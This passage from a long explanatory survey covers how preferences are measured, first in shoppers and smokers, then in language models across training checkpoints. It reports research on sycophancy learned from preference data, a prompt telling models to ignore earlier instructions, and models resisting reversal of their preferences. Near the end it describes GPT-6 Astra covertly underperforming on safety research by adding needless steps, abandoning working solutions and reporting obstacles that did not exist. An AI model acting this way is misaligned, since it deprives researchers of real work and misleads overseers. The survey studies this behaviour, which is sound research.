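Here λ is the extra satisfaction she would get per unit of extra money. The left side is how much better off she would have been in period t with the other bundle, and the right side is the extra cost of that bundle, converted into satisfaction. If the other bundle was cheaper, the right side is negative, so she must have liked it less. A further condition, that α never exceeds λ times the price of good 1, ensures that more of good 1 never makes her worse off, judged by her base tastes.

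For Nora, coffee is good 1, and we can set α to 0 and λ to 1 in spring. The autumn bundle would have cost 2 less in spring than the bundle she bought, so v(autumn) − v(spring) ≤ −2. In autumn, the spring bundle would have cost 2 less and contained 4 fewer coffees, so v(spring) − v(autumn) − 4α ≤ −2λ. Adding the two inequalities gives 4α ≥ 2 + 2λ, so her taste for coffee must have risen, and α/λ must be more than 0.5.

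The ratio α/λ is the change in what she would pay for one more coffee. Adams and colleagues call it the taste wedge and subtract it from the posted price to get a *virtual price*, at which someone with the old tastes would have bought the same things. Nora's virtual price for coffee in autumn must be below 1.5, although the shop charged 2. At 1.5 both bundles would cost 11, and the spring bundle costs more than the autumn one only if the virtual price is lower than that. Her autumn choice then no longer contradicts her spring one. When someone comes to like a good less, its virtual price rises above the posted one, which is why Adams and colleagues compare anti-smoking campaigns to a tax on tobacco.

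Many sets of numbers usually fit, so a computer finds the one with the smallest sum of squared α's by solving a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimization problem. In Nora's case the smallest possible α is 2/3, which requires λ to be 1/3. The wedge is then 2 and the virtual price is 0, as if coffee were free, although a wedge just over 0.5 would have been enough. The wedge is this large because the programme minimizes α, which is in units of satisfaction, and here it does so by making money matter less to Nora in autumn. Since α has no clear meaning by itself, Adams and colleagues report wedges and virtual prices, but the wedges needn't be the smallest that would fit.

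### One changed taste can explain almost anything

Adams and colleagues also proved that a changing taste for a single good can explain any finite record of purchases, provided the person buys a different amount of that good in every period. Suppose the good is tobacco and its virtual price is extremely high. The cost of a bundle then depends almost entirely on how much tobacco it contains, so a bundle with more tobacco was never affordable when the person chose one with less. No two purchases can therefore contradict each other, however she spent the rest of her money.

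Nora may have come to like bread less, rather than coffee more. Her autumn purchases fit her spring tastes if bread felt to her as if it cost more than about 1.33, when its posted price was 1. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

This limits what anyone can claim from purchases. Showing that a model with a changing taste for some good fits the data is very weak evidence that people's taste for it changed, because such a model would nearly always fit. It is more informative to find that a model with stable tastes fits badly. That rules out stable tastes, as long as the model is right in other respects, but researchers still need a separate reason to attribute the change to a particular good.

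### Why British smokers cut down

Between 1980 and 2000, tobacco became much more expensive in Britain relative to other everyday goods, and people also learned more about what smoking does to them. Adams and colleagues wanted to know whether the price rise alone could account for the fall in smoking.

Adams and colleagues used every second year of the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of 7,000 households a year. They followed people who were 25 to 35 in 1980, partly because fewer than 5% of smokers start after 25, and separated those who left school by the legal minimum age of 15 from those who stayed on. The survey covered different households each time, so they tracked positions in the group instead of individuals. A "light" smoker spends a larger share of her budget on tobacco than 55% of her group, a "moderate" smoker more than 65%, and a "heavy" smoker more than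 75%. This method assumes perfect rank-order stability, meaning that changes in taste never alter people's order within their group. Adams and colleagues call the assumption "strong but not incredible".

Rising incomes would have kept contradictions from showing, as Nora's doubled budget did. To avoid this, Adams and colleagues estimated what each group would have bought with just enough money to buy, at the new prices, what it had bought two years earlier. The table shows the estimated share of these budgets spent on tobacco.

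| Smokers | Left school by 15: 1980 | Left school by 15: 2000 | Stayed on: 1980 | Stayed on: 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

Prices alone couldn't explain the fall in any of the six groups, so explaining it required some shift in taste away from tobacco in every group. Among light and moderate smokers, the taste wedges of the two education groups differed significantly, and Adams and colleagues conclude that the tastes of the more educated shifted further. Among heavy smokers, the difference was not significant. The tastes of heavy smokers with less schooling barely changed in some years, which the researchers think may reflect addiction.

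The conclusion about education is weaker than the one about prices. Adams and colleagues measured every group's tastes against those of less educated heavy smokers in 1980, so a gap between two groups includes any difference that existed at the start, which appears from the table to have been large. When they analyzed light and heavy drinkers separately, leaving out light smokers, the difference by education was significant in only one of four comparisons, the one for moderate smokers who were light drinkers.

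### Information, habit and shared budgets

It's unclear whether these smokers' values changed, because beliefs about the risks of smoking changed too. In 1984, 45.2% of more educated people and 39.8% of less educated people believed that smoking causes heart disease. By 1996, the figures were 83.3% and 72.4%. (Adams and colleagues also give a 1984 figure of 25.8% for everyone, which can't be right if the figures for the two groups are.) Adams and colleagues didn't test whether this knowledge caused the shift in taste. If it did, smokers may have cared about their health just as much in 1980, and cut down for the same reason that the shopper in the earlier example switched toothpaste.

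It is also hard to separate the effect of information from the effect of price, because governments often change both at once. Rees-Jones and Rozema (2023) point out in *Price Isn't Everything* that lawmakers who want to tax cigarettes or alcohol typically have to argue in public that people should consume less. Smokers who cut down after a tax rise may be responding to the argument as well as the price.

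Habits can have the same effect on people's choices as a change in taste. Someone who smoked heavily last year may want more cigarettes this year than someone who didn't, even if the two have the same underlying preferences. In *Habits Revealed*, Crawford (2010) developed a test for a model in which satisfaction depends partly on what a person consumed in the previous period. Allowing for habits made the model fit a panel of household purchases considerably better. But some households' purchases fit at least three different models, which can't all be right, so Crawford warns that passing the test doesn't show that people have such habits. Failing it isn't conclusive either, because a small recording error can make a household fail. Crawford therefore calculates how large the errors would have to be to explain a failure, so that researchers can compare them with the errors they expect in the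 survey.

Adams and colleagues used two-year gaps partly to let smoking habits fade, but two years may not be long enough. *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (2013) reports that a model in which habits build up and wear out like durable goods predicted Spanish households' cigarette purchases better than models with short-lived habits or none. If British smokers were similar, a price rise that made them smoke less in 1982 could have kept lowering their demand for years, and some of this would look like a change in taste.

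Habits also make it harder to tell from what someone will pay for a thing how much they enjoy it now. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, gives the example of sugar. A shopper who thinks ahead will pay less than today's pleasure is worth to her if eating sugar today makes it less enjoyable tomorrow, but she may pay more if it leaves her craving more. In records of cereal purchases, some households' choices looked more consistent when the analysis allowed for such habits.

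Most purchase records also cover whole households, and couples decide together. Economists commonly assume that single and partnered people have the same range of preferences. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tested this by checking whether couples' purchases could be explained if each partner had the preferences of some single person. The assumption failed in Dutch, Russian and Spanish panels. This doesn't necessarily mean that moving in together changes people's preferences, because people with certain preferences may be more likely to find a partner. As with cohort replacement, a group's preferences can change because different people belong to it.

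### Choices in experiments

Experimenters can give everyone the same options, which removes differences in prices and in the opportunity to choose. They still need to know whether the same person chooses similarly on different occasions, and the largest body of evidence on this concerns risk. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 33 long-running panels, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of willingness to take risks. They estimated each measure's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error, by modelling how correlations between repeated tests weaken over time.

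| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Are you generally willing to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Share of risky lotteries chosen | 0.25 | 0.20 |

About three quarters of the variation in the behavioural tasks was noise. The frequency questions ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age, but the tasks showed no clear pattern with age. A researcher who relied on the tasks would probably miss that young people change more than older people.

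Correlations between different types of measure were only about 0.1 or lower, which is too low for noise alone to explain. If self-descriptions and tasks measured the same trait, their reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would imply a correlation of about √(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. The measures seem to pick up different things. For example, dangerous driving requires a car, heavy drinking may be an addiction, and someone who is bad at arithmetic may misjudge a lottery. So it would be rash to conclude that someone has become a more cautious person because she picks fewer risky lotteries than she did five years ago.

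In *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, Chuang and Schechter (2015) found the same weakness in rural Paraguay, where they surveyed villagers and ran experiments with them between 2002 and 2010. In 2002 the villagers could bet up to 8,000 guaraníes, two thirds of a day's wages, on the roll of a die. In 2007 and 2009 they chose between imaginary sums, such as 50,000 guaraníes for certain or an even chance of 20,000 or 100,000.

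| What Chuang and Schechter compared | Years | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a die, then imaginary lotteries | 2002 and 2007 | 140 | 0.07 |
| The same imaginary lotteries | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | −0.06 |
| Extra money needed to wait a month | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.43 |
| Money given to an unknown villager | 2007 and 2009 | 41 | −0.11 |
| Survey question on trust in villagers | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.53 |
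| Survey question on trust in villagers | 2002 and 2010 | 39 | 0.44 |

The villagers had a median of five years of schooling, and many probably didn't understand the lotteries. In 2007, even after a second explanation, 19% chose 50,000 for certain over an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, although the gamble could never leave them worse off. In 2009, 27% did. If an equal number chose the gamble by luck, 38% were guessing in 2007 and 54% in 2009. But leaving out those who made the obvious mistake didn't raise the correlations, so confusion of that kind can't fully explain why they were low.

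Answers to the survey questions were more stable, though not always. Trust in villagers correlated at only 0.14 between 2002 and 2007. The samples are small. Answers about trust also depend partly on what people believe about others, so a robbery could change a victim's answer without changing what they care about. Chuang and Schechter also suggest that people may give steady answers because they know what a respectable person is supposed to say.

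Income can change a choice even when the options and the person's attitude to risk stay the same. Suppose a villager's satisfaction is the logarithm of all the money she has, so that each extra guaraní matters less the more she has. She can choose between a certain 50,000 and an even chance of 20,000 or 100,000. If she has 10,000, the safe option gives her ln 60, or 4.09 (counting in thousands), and the gamble gives the average of ln 30 and ln 110, or 4.05, so she takes the safe option. If she has 100,000, the safe option gives 5.01 and the gamble 5.04, so she gambles. An observer who didn't know her savings had grown would think she had become more willing to take risks.

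Chuang and Schechter therefore allowed for income, age, sex, schooling and village, but the risk choices remained unstable. Changes in income and thefts didn't explain the choices either, and the main link with illness was that people who had been ill gave away less money. Studies of larger shocks have produced conflicting results. In Chuang and Schechter's review, five studies found that people became more averse to risk after natural disasters, six found that they became less so, and two found no effect or no consistent one. Researchers usually have no measurements from before the disaster, and it is hard to find a comparable group that escaped it.

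Some experiments are less noisy. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger paid around 1,400 people according to their choices between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. The group's overall choices didn't change over two years, and the correlation for those who took part twice was about 0.40. That is close to the Paraguayan figure for waiting a month, so choices about waiting may be easier to understand than lotteries. Experiments that found no correlation may also be missing from the record, because researchers are less likely to write them up.

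Even well-understood tasks can lead to different conclusions than self-descriptions do. *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) used both to measure the preferences of 4,282 Dutch workers, and matched the results to official records of marriages, divorces and births. People who had divorced in the past year took fewer risks in only one of two paid tasks and didn't describe themselves as more cautious. New parents called themselves more patient but didn't choose more patiently. Nearly all such differences were limited to people who had married, divorced or had their first child in the past year. But the study measured preferences only in spring 2020, so it compared different people, who may already have differed before these events.

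Bokern and colleagues also describe a German study in which married people held riskier investments than single people, yet said they were less willing to take risks. Marriage may have made them more cautious while giving them a second income to fall back on. If so, anyone inferring the change in their preferences from their investments would get its direction wrong.

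## Scoring a model's answers at successive checkpoints

When researchers measured people's willingness to take risks, questions gave steadier results than experiments. Questions are also the easiest instrument to use on a language model, because a researcher can ask every checkpoint the same ones. The model answers closed questions, like the portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire, by rating them on a scale. It answers open questions in its own words, and a second model classifies those answers.

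Studies of both kinds suggest that supervised fine-tuning has the largest effect on the positions a model takes. Preference optimization can also shift a model's answers, sometimes through data that look neutral.

### Questionnaires written for people

In early 2024, Kovač and colleagues compared models' profiles after chats on different topics and also measured rank-order stability in 21 models. Rank-order stability can only be measured in a group, so they had each model fill in Schwartz's questionnaire as 60 characters from Tolkien's books, or as 50 real people. They then checked whether the characters or people kept their order on each value when the topic of the chat changed. The best model's correlation was 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Studies of humans found higher correlations, 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28, even though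 growing up is a bigger change than a new chat topic.

The two measures gave different results in longer conversations. When Mixtral, the steadiest model, exchanged 43 messages before the questionnaire instead of 3, its rank-order correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.15 as its characters became more alike, but each character's own profile stayed about as consistent as before.

In this early study, when the models weren't playing a role, every fine-tuned model had a steadier profile than its base model, the version that has only been through pre-training. Scores from checkpoints at the start of post-training are therefore likely to be noisier than scores from the end.

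Base models are hard to question because they tend to continue a text instead of following an instruction. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives this as the reason base models show only weak political leanings. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned every model before testing it so that it would learn to answer with the number of an option. Some of the difference between a base model and its first fine-tuned checkpoint may therefore reflect how well each can take the test.

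Even a model that can answer the test questions doesn't always give the same answer twice. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put questions based on the World Values Survey to 106 models, with 150,000 queries per model, and treated the full spread of a model's answers as its values. With only one answer per question from each checkpoint, a researcher couldn't tell this spread from drift.

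### Checking test items against people's scores

The well-known questionnaires were probably in the models' training data, so models may reproduce answers from it. The items are also abstract, and a model that rates tradition as important may give advice that doesn't reflect that rating. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from realistic requests to avoid both problems. It has 520 items, made by pairing each of 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column with five different responses written by GPT-4o.

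The researchers then had to find out which value each response expresses. Han and colleagues asked 681 people, about 46 for each item, "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" The same people filled in the 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire. If people who score high on tradition tend to agree with a response, and people who score low tend not to, the response is a usable test of tradition. The usual method, asking people or a model to label each response, records what the text appears to be about, which may not be the value it tests.

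They kept an item for a value if the correlation was at least 0.3 and statistically significant. When they applied the same check to samples from two older datasets, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write responses that expressed a particular value, about 11% of the responses did so.

Researchers asked 44 models how similar each response was to their own thoughts, using six versions of the prompt, three of which reversed the order of the options. They then averaged the ratings for each value and centred the results. Most models ranked benevolence, security and self-direction highest, and tradition, power and achievement lowest. Smaller models gave all ten values similar scores, so the differences between a small model's values may be too slight to grow or shrink much.

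The validation is weaker than it looks because up to two in five of the correlations behind it could be due to chance. Han and colleagues found 549 correlations beyond ±0.3 among 5,200 possible pairs of a response and a value. With 46 people per item, about 220 pairs (4%) would pass that mark by chance even if no response were related to any value, so the total is still far more than chance would produce. Models also answered items for the same value consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power.

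Schwartz's ten values describe how priorities relate to one another in people, and the priorities of models may relate differently. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed text that models wrote freely. One program extracted statements that expressed a value, and another scored how far each statement supported or opposed it, agreeing with psychologists about 90% of the time. Analysis of 33 models, each tested under 21 different instructions, produced five broad factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. These fit the models' answers better than Schwartz's values did.

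### How "Value Drifts" scores a checkpoint

Bhatia and colleagues also let models answer freely, but score the answers more simply, by which side the model takes on a public issue. They started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for a study of chatbots. They rephrased the prompts as questions, grouped them by subject, and chose 11 topics on which people clearly disagree, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and climate action. After removing purely factual questions, they drew 50 at random for each topic, 550 in all.

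At each checkpoint, the model answers every question five times. GPT-4o reads each answer and decides whether it supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. Bhatia and colleagues don't just count its verdicts. They use the probability that GPT-4o gives to each of the three options, so a lukewarm answer might score 0.6 for support, 0.4 for neutral and 0 for oppose. They average these probabilities over the 250 answers on a topic:

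v(t) = average probability of the stance, over all answers on the topic at checkpoint t

Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers. The results therefore don't depend much on which of these two models judges the answers, although both could make the same mistakes.

*Drift magnitude* is the change in a stance between two checkpoints, t and t′, usually the start and end of a training stage:

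drift magnitude = v(t′) − v(t)

The values for the three stances (support, neutral and oppose) always add up to 1, so their drift magnitudes add up to 0. If support rises, neutral and oppose together must fall by the same amount, much as a rise in one centred score means a fall in at least one other.

*Drift time* is the share of the training stage that passes before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest point:

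drift time = steps until v is within the 95% confidence interval of its extreme ÷ all steps in the stage

Suppose a stage lasts 1,000 steps. The neutral score starts at 0.40, reaches 0.66 at step 200, peaks at 0.70 at step 600 and ends at 0.68. If the confidence interval around the peak runs from 0.65 to 0.75, the score first enters it at step 200. The drift time is 0.2 and the drift magnitude is 0.28.

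Drift time can mislead in two ways. A test with fewer questions has a wider confidence interval, so the score enters it sooner and the drift looks faster. If a stance hardly changes, its first score may already lie inside the interval, which also gives a short drift time. A short drift time is evidence of fast change only when the magnitude is large.

### Fine-tuning moves the answers early

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. Their datasets were WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that an older OpenAI model generated.

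Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral score on immigration by 0.38, and the score was close to its peak after 9% of training. The whole stage took about 6,000 steps, so 9% is roughly the first checkpoint, at step 500, when the model had seen about 64,000 examples. The shift could have happened much sooner, because nobody measured the score between the start of training and that checkpoint.

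When Bhatia and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca, the neutral score rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. The difference matches the training data. They picked out the examples in each dataset that were closest to their test questions and had a model classify them. It classified 72% of the WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive.

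Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. *Helpfulness Hurts* describes a similar side effect in a model previously trained to show compassion for animals.

The base model in *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) scored 60% on a test of compassion. Fine-tuning it on general helpful responses lowered the score to 36%, while fine-tuning it on code produced a score of 65%, which is not a significant change. The main comparison uses only 30 questions, but the drop to 36% is hard to explain by chance.

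These are all small models. The best evidence from large ones comes from a follow-up that Bhatia and colleagues cite, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). Engels and colleagues took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and compared them with the versions Google had released. The two kinds of model behaved similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful and harmless requests, and a programming task that tempted them to cheat.

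The researchers call this an informal update and warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini. It also concerns safety behaviour rather than political positions, and compares only end points, so it can't show when during fine-tuning the behaviour appeared. Still, the result makes it less likely that fine-tuning is important only in small models.

### Preference data with and without a difference in values

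Bhatia and colleagues applied preference optimization to their fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets and three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't, but both compare the model during training with the fine-tuned version it started from. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) doesn't make that comparison, and it mostly stops changing the model once the preferred response is ahead by a fixed margin.

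Bhatia and colleagues report little change. On abortion, immigration and climate action, training on one of the datasets raised the support score by between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the topic and algorithm. But the top of that range is not so small, since SimPO's 0.27 on climate action is larger than the 0.15 by which fine-tuning on Alpaca raised support for immigration.

They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses express nearly the same values. When they scored the responses for stance, the two responses in most pairs had similar scores. The responses differed more in length, tone and style. A model can't learn to oppose immigration, for example, from pairs in which neither response opposes it.

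To test this, they made pairs that did differ by having another model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one in favour of a position and one against it. In one version of the dataset the supportive response was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. The table shows how much the favoured stance rose in the small Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

| Algorithm | Immigration: trained to support | Immigration: trained to oppose | Abortion: trained to support | Abortion: trained to oppose |
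|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

So preference optimization can change a model's positions a great deal if the two responses in each pair express different positions. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards, but moves it only partway towards one it doesn't. The immigration results fit that claim, but the abortion results don't, because there the model moved at least as far towards opposition as towards support.

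The differences between the algorithms are less certain. Bhatia and colleagues used the settings that earlier work recommended for each one, and DPO's learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, was 20 times as high as that of the other two. This higher rate may explain some of DPO's apparent strength. The results also depend on the starting model. PPO barely moved the model trained on WildChat, but when the researchers trained the Alpaca version to oppose immigration, PPO raised its opposition by 0.37 and DPO by 0.26.

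### Neutral-looking pairs can still change a model

Developers who check preference pairs for visible differences between the two responses can still miss a change in values. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a checkpoint from each stage. They asked it factual questions that it could answer correctly, objected to its answers, and counted how often it gave in. The 7-billion-parameter version gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

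Nothing in the data seemed to teach this. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved more than one exchange. In 11 pairs the user made a factual correction, and none of those showed a model giving in to a false correction.

The cause seems to be which model wrote each response. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred response and a very small one wrote the rejected response, and the large model was more than 22 times as likely as the small one to give in to users. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%. DPO apparently learns from a faint difference between the two models' responses, spread over the whole dataset, and filtering out suspicious examples didn't remove it.

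This doesn't refute Bhatia and colleagues' explanation, because giving in to users is a habit rather than a position on immigration. But it does mean that scoring pairs one at a time can miss a difference that matters across many pairs. The same may be true of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often does surprisingly little to remove the trait.

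Other studies of the OLMo models also find changes after fine-tuning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured the share of bias in the same 7-billion-parameter model at 18% after pre-training, 36% after fine-tuning, 46% after DPO and 52% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The last two stages together added almost as much as fine-tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that OLMo 3's checkpoints all leaned the same way on political questions and differed only in how strongly. Later training may strengthen a tendency more often than it reverses one.

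### Whether later training can undo a preference

Liu and colleagues tested reversal directly, with closed questions. They chose survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Their agreement score counts how often a model sides with each group:

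agreement = answers matching group 1 ÷ (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A model that matches the Democratic majority on 60 questions and the Republican majority on 40 scores 0.6. The score excludes answers that match neither majority.

All three models (7 to 8 billion parameters) exaggerated the imbalance in their training data when they answered directly. For example, a model whose training set was 70% Democratic tended to score above 0.7. The models also showed the same preference, but more weakly, on questions the training data hadn't covered.

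Liu and colleagues then took 11 fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, with scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to 0.5 when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO on an evenly mixed dataset left each version close to where it had started. This difference makes sense because a model learns to reproduce an even split from balanced examples, while balanced comparisons push it equally in both directions. DPO needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle.

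Two checkpoints with the same score can differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. Liu and colleagues took models that favoured Democratic answers and told them to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of those answers, while those that had favoured Democrats from the start switched on 14%.

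### When a changed score isn't a changed value

The neutrality that models learned from WildChat may be partly a matter of style. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from the dataset and found that 62% were refusals and 38% balanced discussions. If the model's new neutral answers had the same mix, refusals would account for about 0.24 of the 0.38 rise on immigration. A fourth category for refusals would have separated them from balanced answers.

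The label "support" can also be ambiguous. When Bhatia and colleagues used DPO to train the small Llama model towards responses that oppose racism, its score for opposing racism rose by 0.15, but its score for supporting racism rose by 0.18. An average over all 11 topics would have hidden this result. Training on anti-racist responses seems unlikely to have made the model more racist, so GPT-4o may have counted some answers as supportive because they agreed that racism is a serious problem.

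Results also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers, as many current models do. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned first matched the mixture in their training data instead of exaggerating it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that was fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked about other things, such as whether it would accept more resources than a task needed. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Comparing checkpoints only with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that appears when a user turns it off to save time or money.

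## Measuring a model's values from its choices, work and internal activations

A model's answers can stay the same when its values change, or change only in style. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that depends less on how a model describes its views. They make it choose between pairs of outcomes, compare how much work it does on tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, or examine the numbers it computes before it answers. These methods have revealed things that ordinary questions missed, but researchers can still mistake caution or obedience for a value.

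### Fitting a utility scale to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked it to answer "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out and a model that always answered "A" would come out as indifferent. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked the pairs likely to be most informative.

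They then looked for a single scale that would explain the choices. A model's *utility* for an outcome is its place on that scale. Because models don't always choose the same way, the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the chance that it picks x over y is:

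P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance on the scale into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

Suppose a model picks clean water for a village over a pet parrot 84% of the time, and the parrot over property rights for AIs 84% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root in the formula is 1, and an 84% preference corresponds to a gap of one unit, so we can write the utilities as 1, 0 and −1. The formula then predicts that the model will pick clean water over property rights 98% of the time. If it does, one scale fits all three results. If it usually picks property rights instead, its preferences form a cycle and no scale will fit them well.

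If choices were random, a quarter of all triples would form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of triples did. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models.

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues calculate the *cosine similarity* of their utilities. They multiply the two models' utilities for each outcome, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared utilities. Suppose more training leads our model to put property rights above the parrot, changing its utilities from 1, 0 and −1 to 1, −1 and 0. The similarity to its earlier self is then (1 × 1 + 0 × −1 + −1 × 0) ÷ (√2 × √2), or 0.5. The similarity would be 1 if the priorities were identical and −1 if they were reversed.

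This measure ignores how strongly the model prefers one thing to another. If the utilities went from 1, 0 and −1 to 2, 0 and −2, the similarity would be 1, even though the model would now pick clean water over the parrot 98% of the time instead of 84%. Mazeika and colleagues used the measure to compare different models and found that larger models had utilities more similar to each other, probably because developers train them on much the same text.

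### Do fitted utilities show values?

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports a common view that models merely reproduce biases in their training data. Mazeika and colleagues argue, however, that a collection of separate biases wouldn't add up to a consistent ranking. Larger models also tended to assign a gamble a utility close to the average for its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A linear formula could estimate a large model's utilities from its activations almost as accurately as fitting them to its choices did.

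These results rule out random answers. But a model that always picked what it expected most people to prefer would also have consistent preferences, and a more capable model would presumably predict people's preferences better. So we can't tell from consistency alone whether a model is following its own priorities or predicting other people's.

Another objection is that these choices are hypothetical, so nothing happens as a result of them. Mazeika and colleagues themselves class their data as mostly stated preferences. They checked whether the utilities predict what a model says when it isn't limited to two options, for example when asked which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but these answers are also about hypothetical choices.

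Beliefs can also interfere with measuring a model's values from its choices, as they do with people's purchases. The prompt presents each outcome as an observation about the world and asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, so the model might choose based on what else an outcome suggests. For example, a model that reads that AIs can own property may infer a lot about the government that allowed it.

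The most striking results also depend on a further calculation. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, they fit a curve to the utility of saving N people:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(gap ÷ a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. With a gap of 0.23, it takes ten people from one country to match one from the other if the slope is 0.1, but only about three if the slope is 0.2. The exchange rate could therefore change a lot between two checkpoints only because the model had become more sensitive to the number of people.

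Training can change the utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, its political bias decreased, including in scenarios it wasn't trained on. They also asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, though this doesn't mean they would act to prevent those reversals.

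### Comparing effort on matched tasks

If a model regularly gets further with one of two equally hard tasks, something about the other must be holding it back. OpenAI used this idea to investigate its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Some OpenAI researchers had noticed that Astra added needless steps to safety research, gave up on solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researcher switched models.

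OpenAI published the results in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the company made pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the comments, documentation and names of variables and functions differed, presenting one version as AI safety research and the other as capabilities research, which aims to make AI more able. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work Astra completed.

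Astra completed about 10% of the items when the work was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. If Astra's gap arose only because the safety wording made the code harder to follow, Sol should have shown one too.

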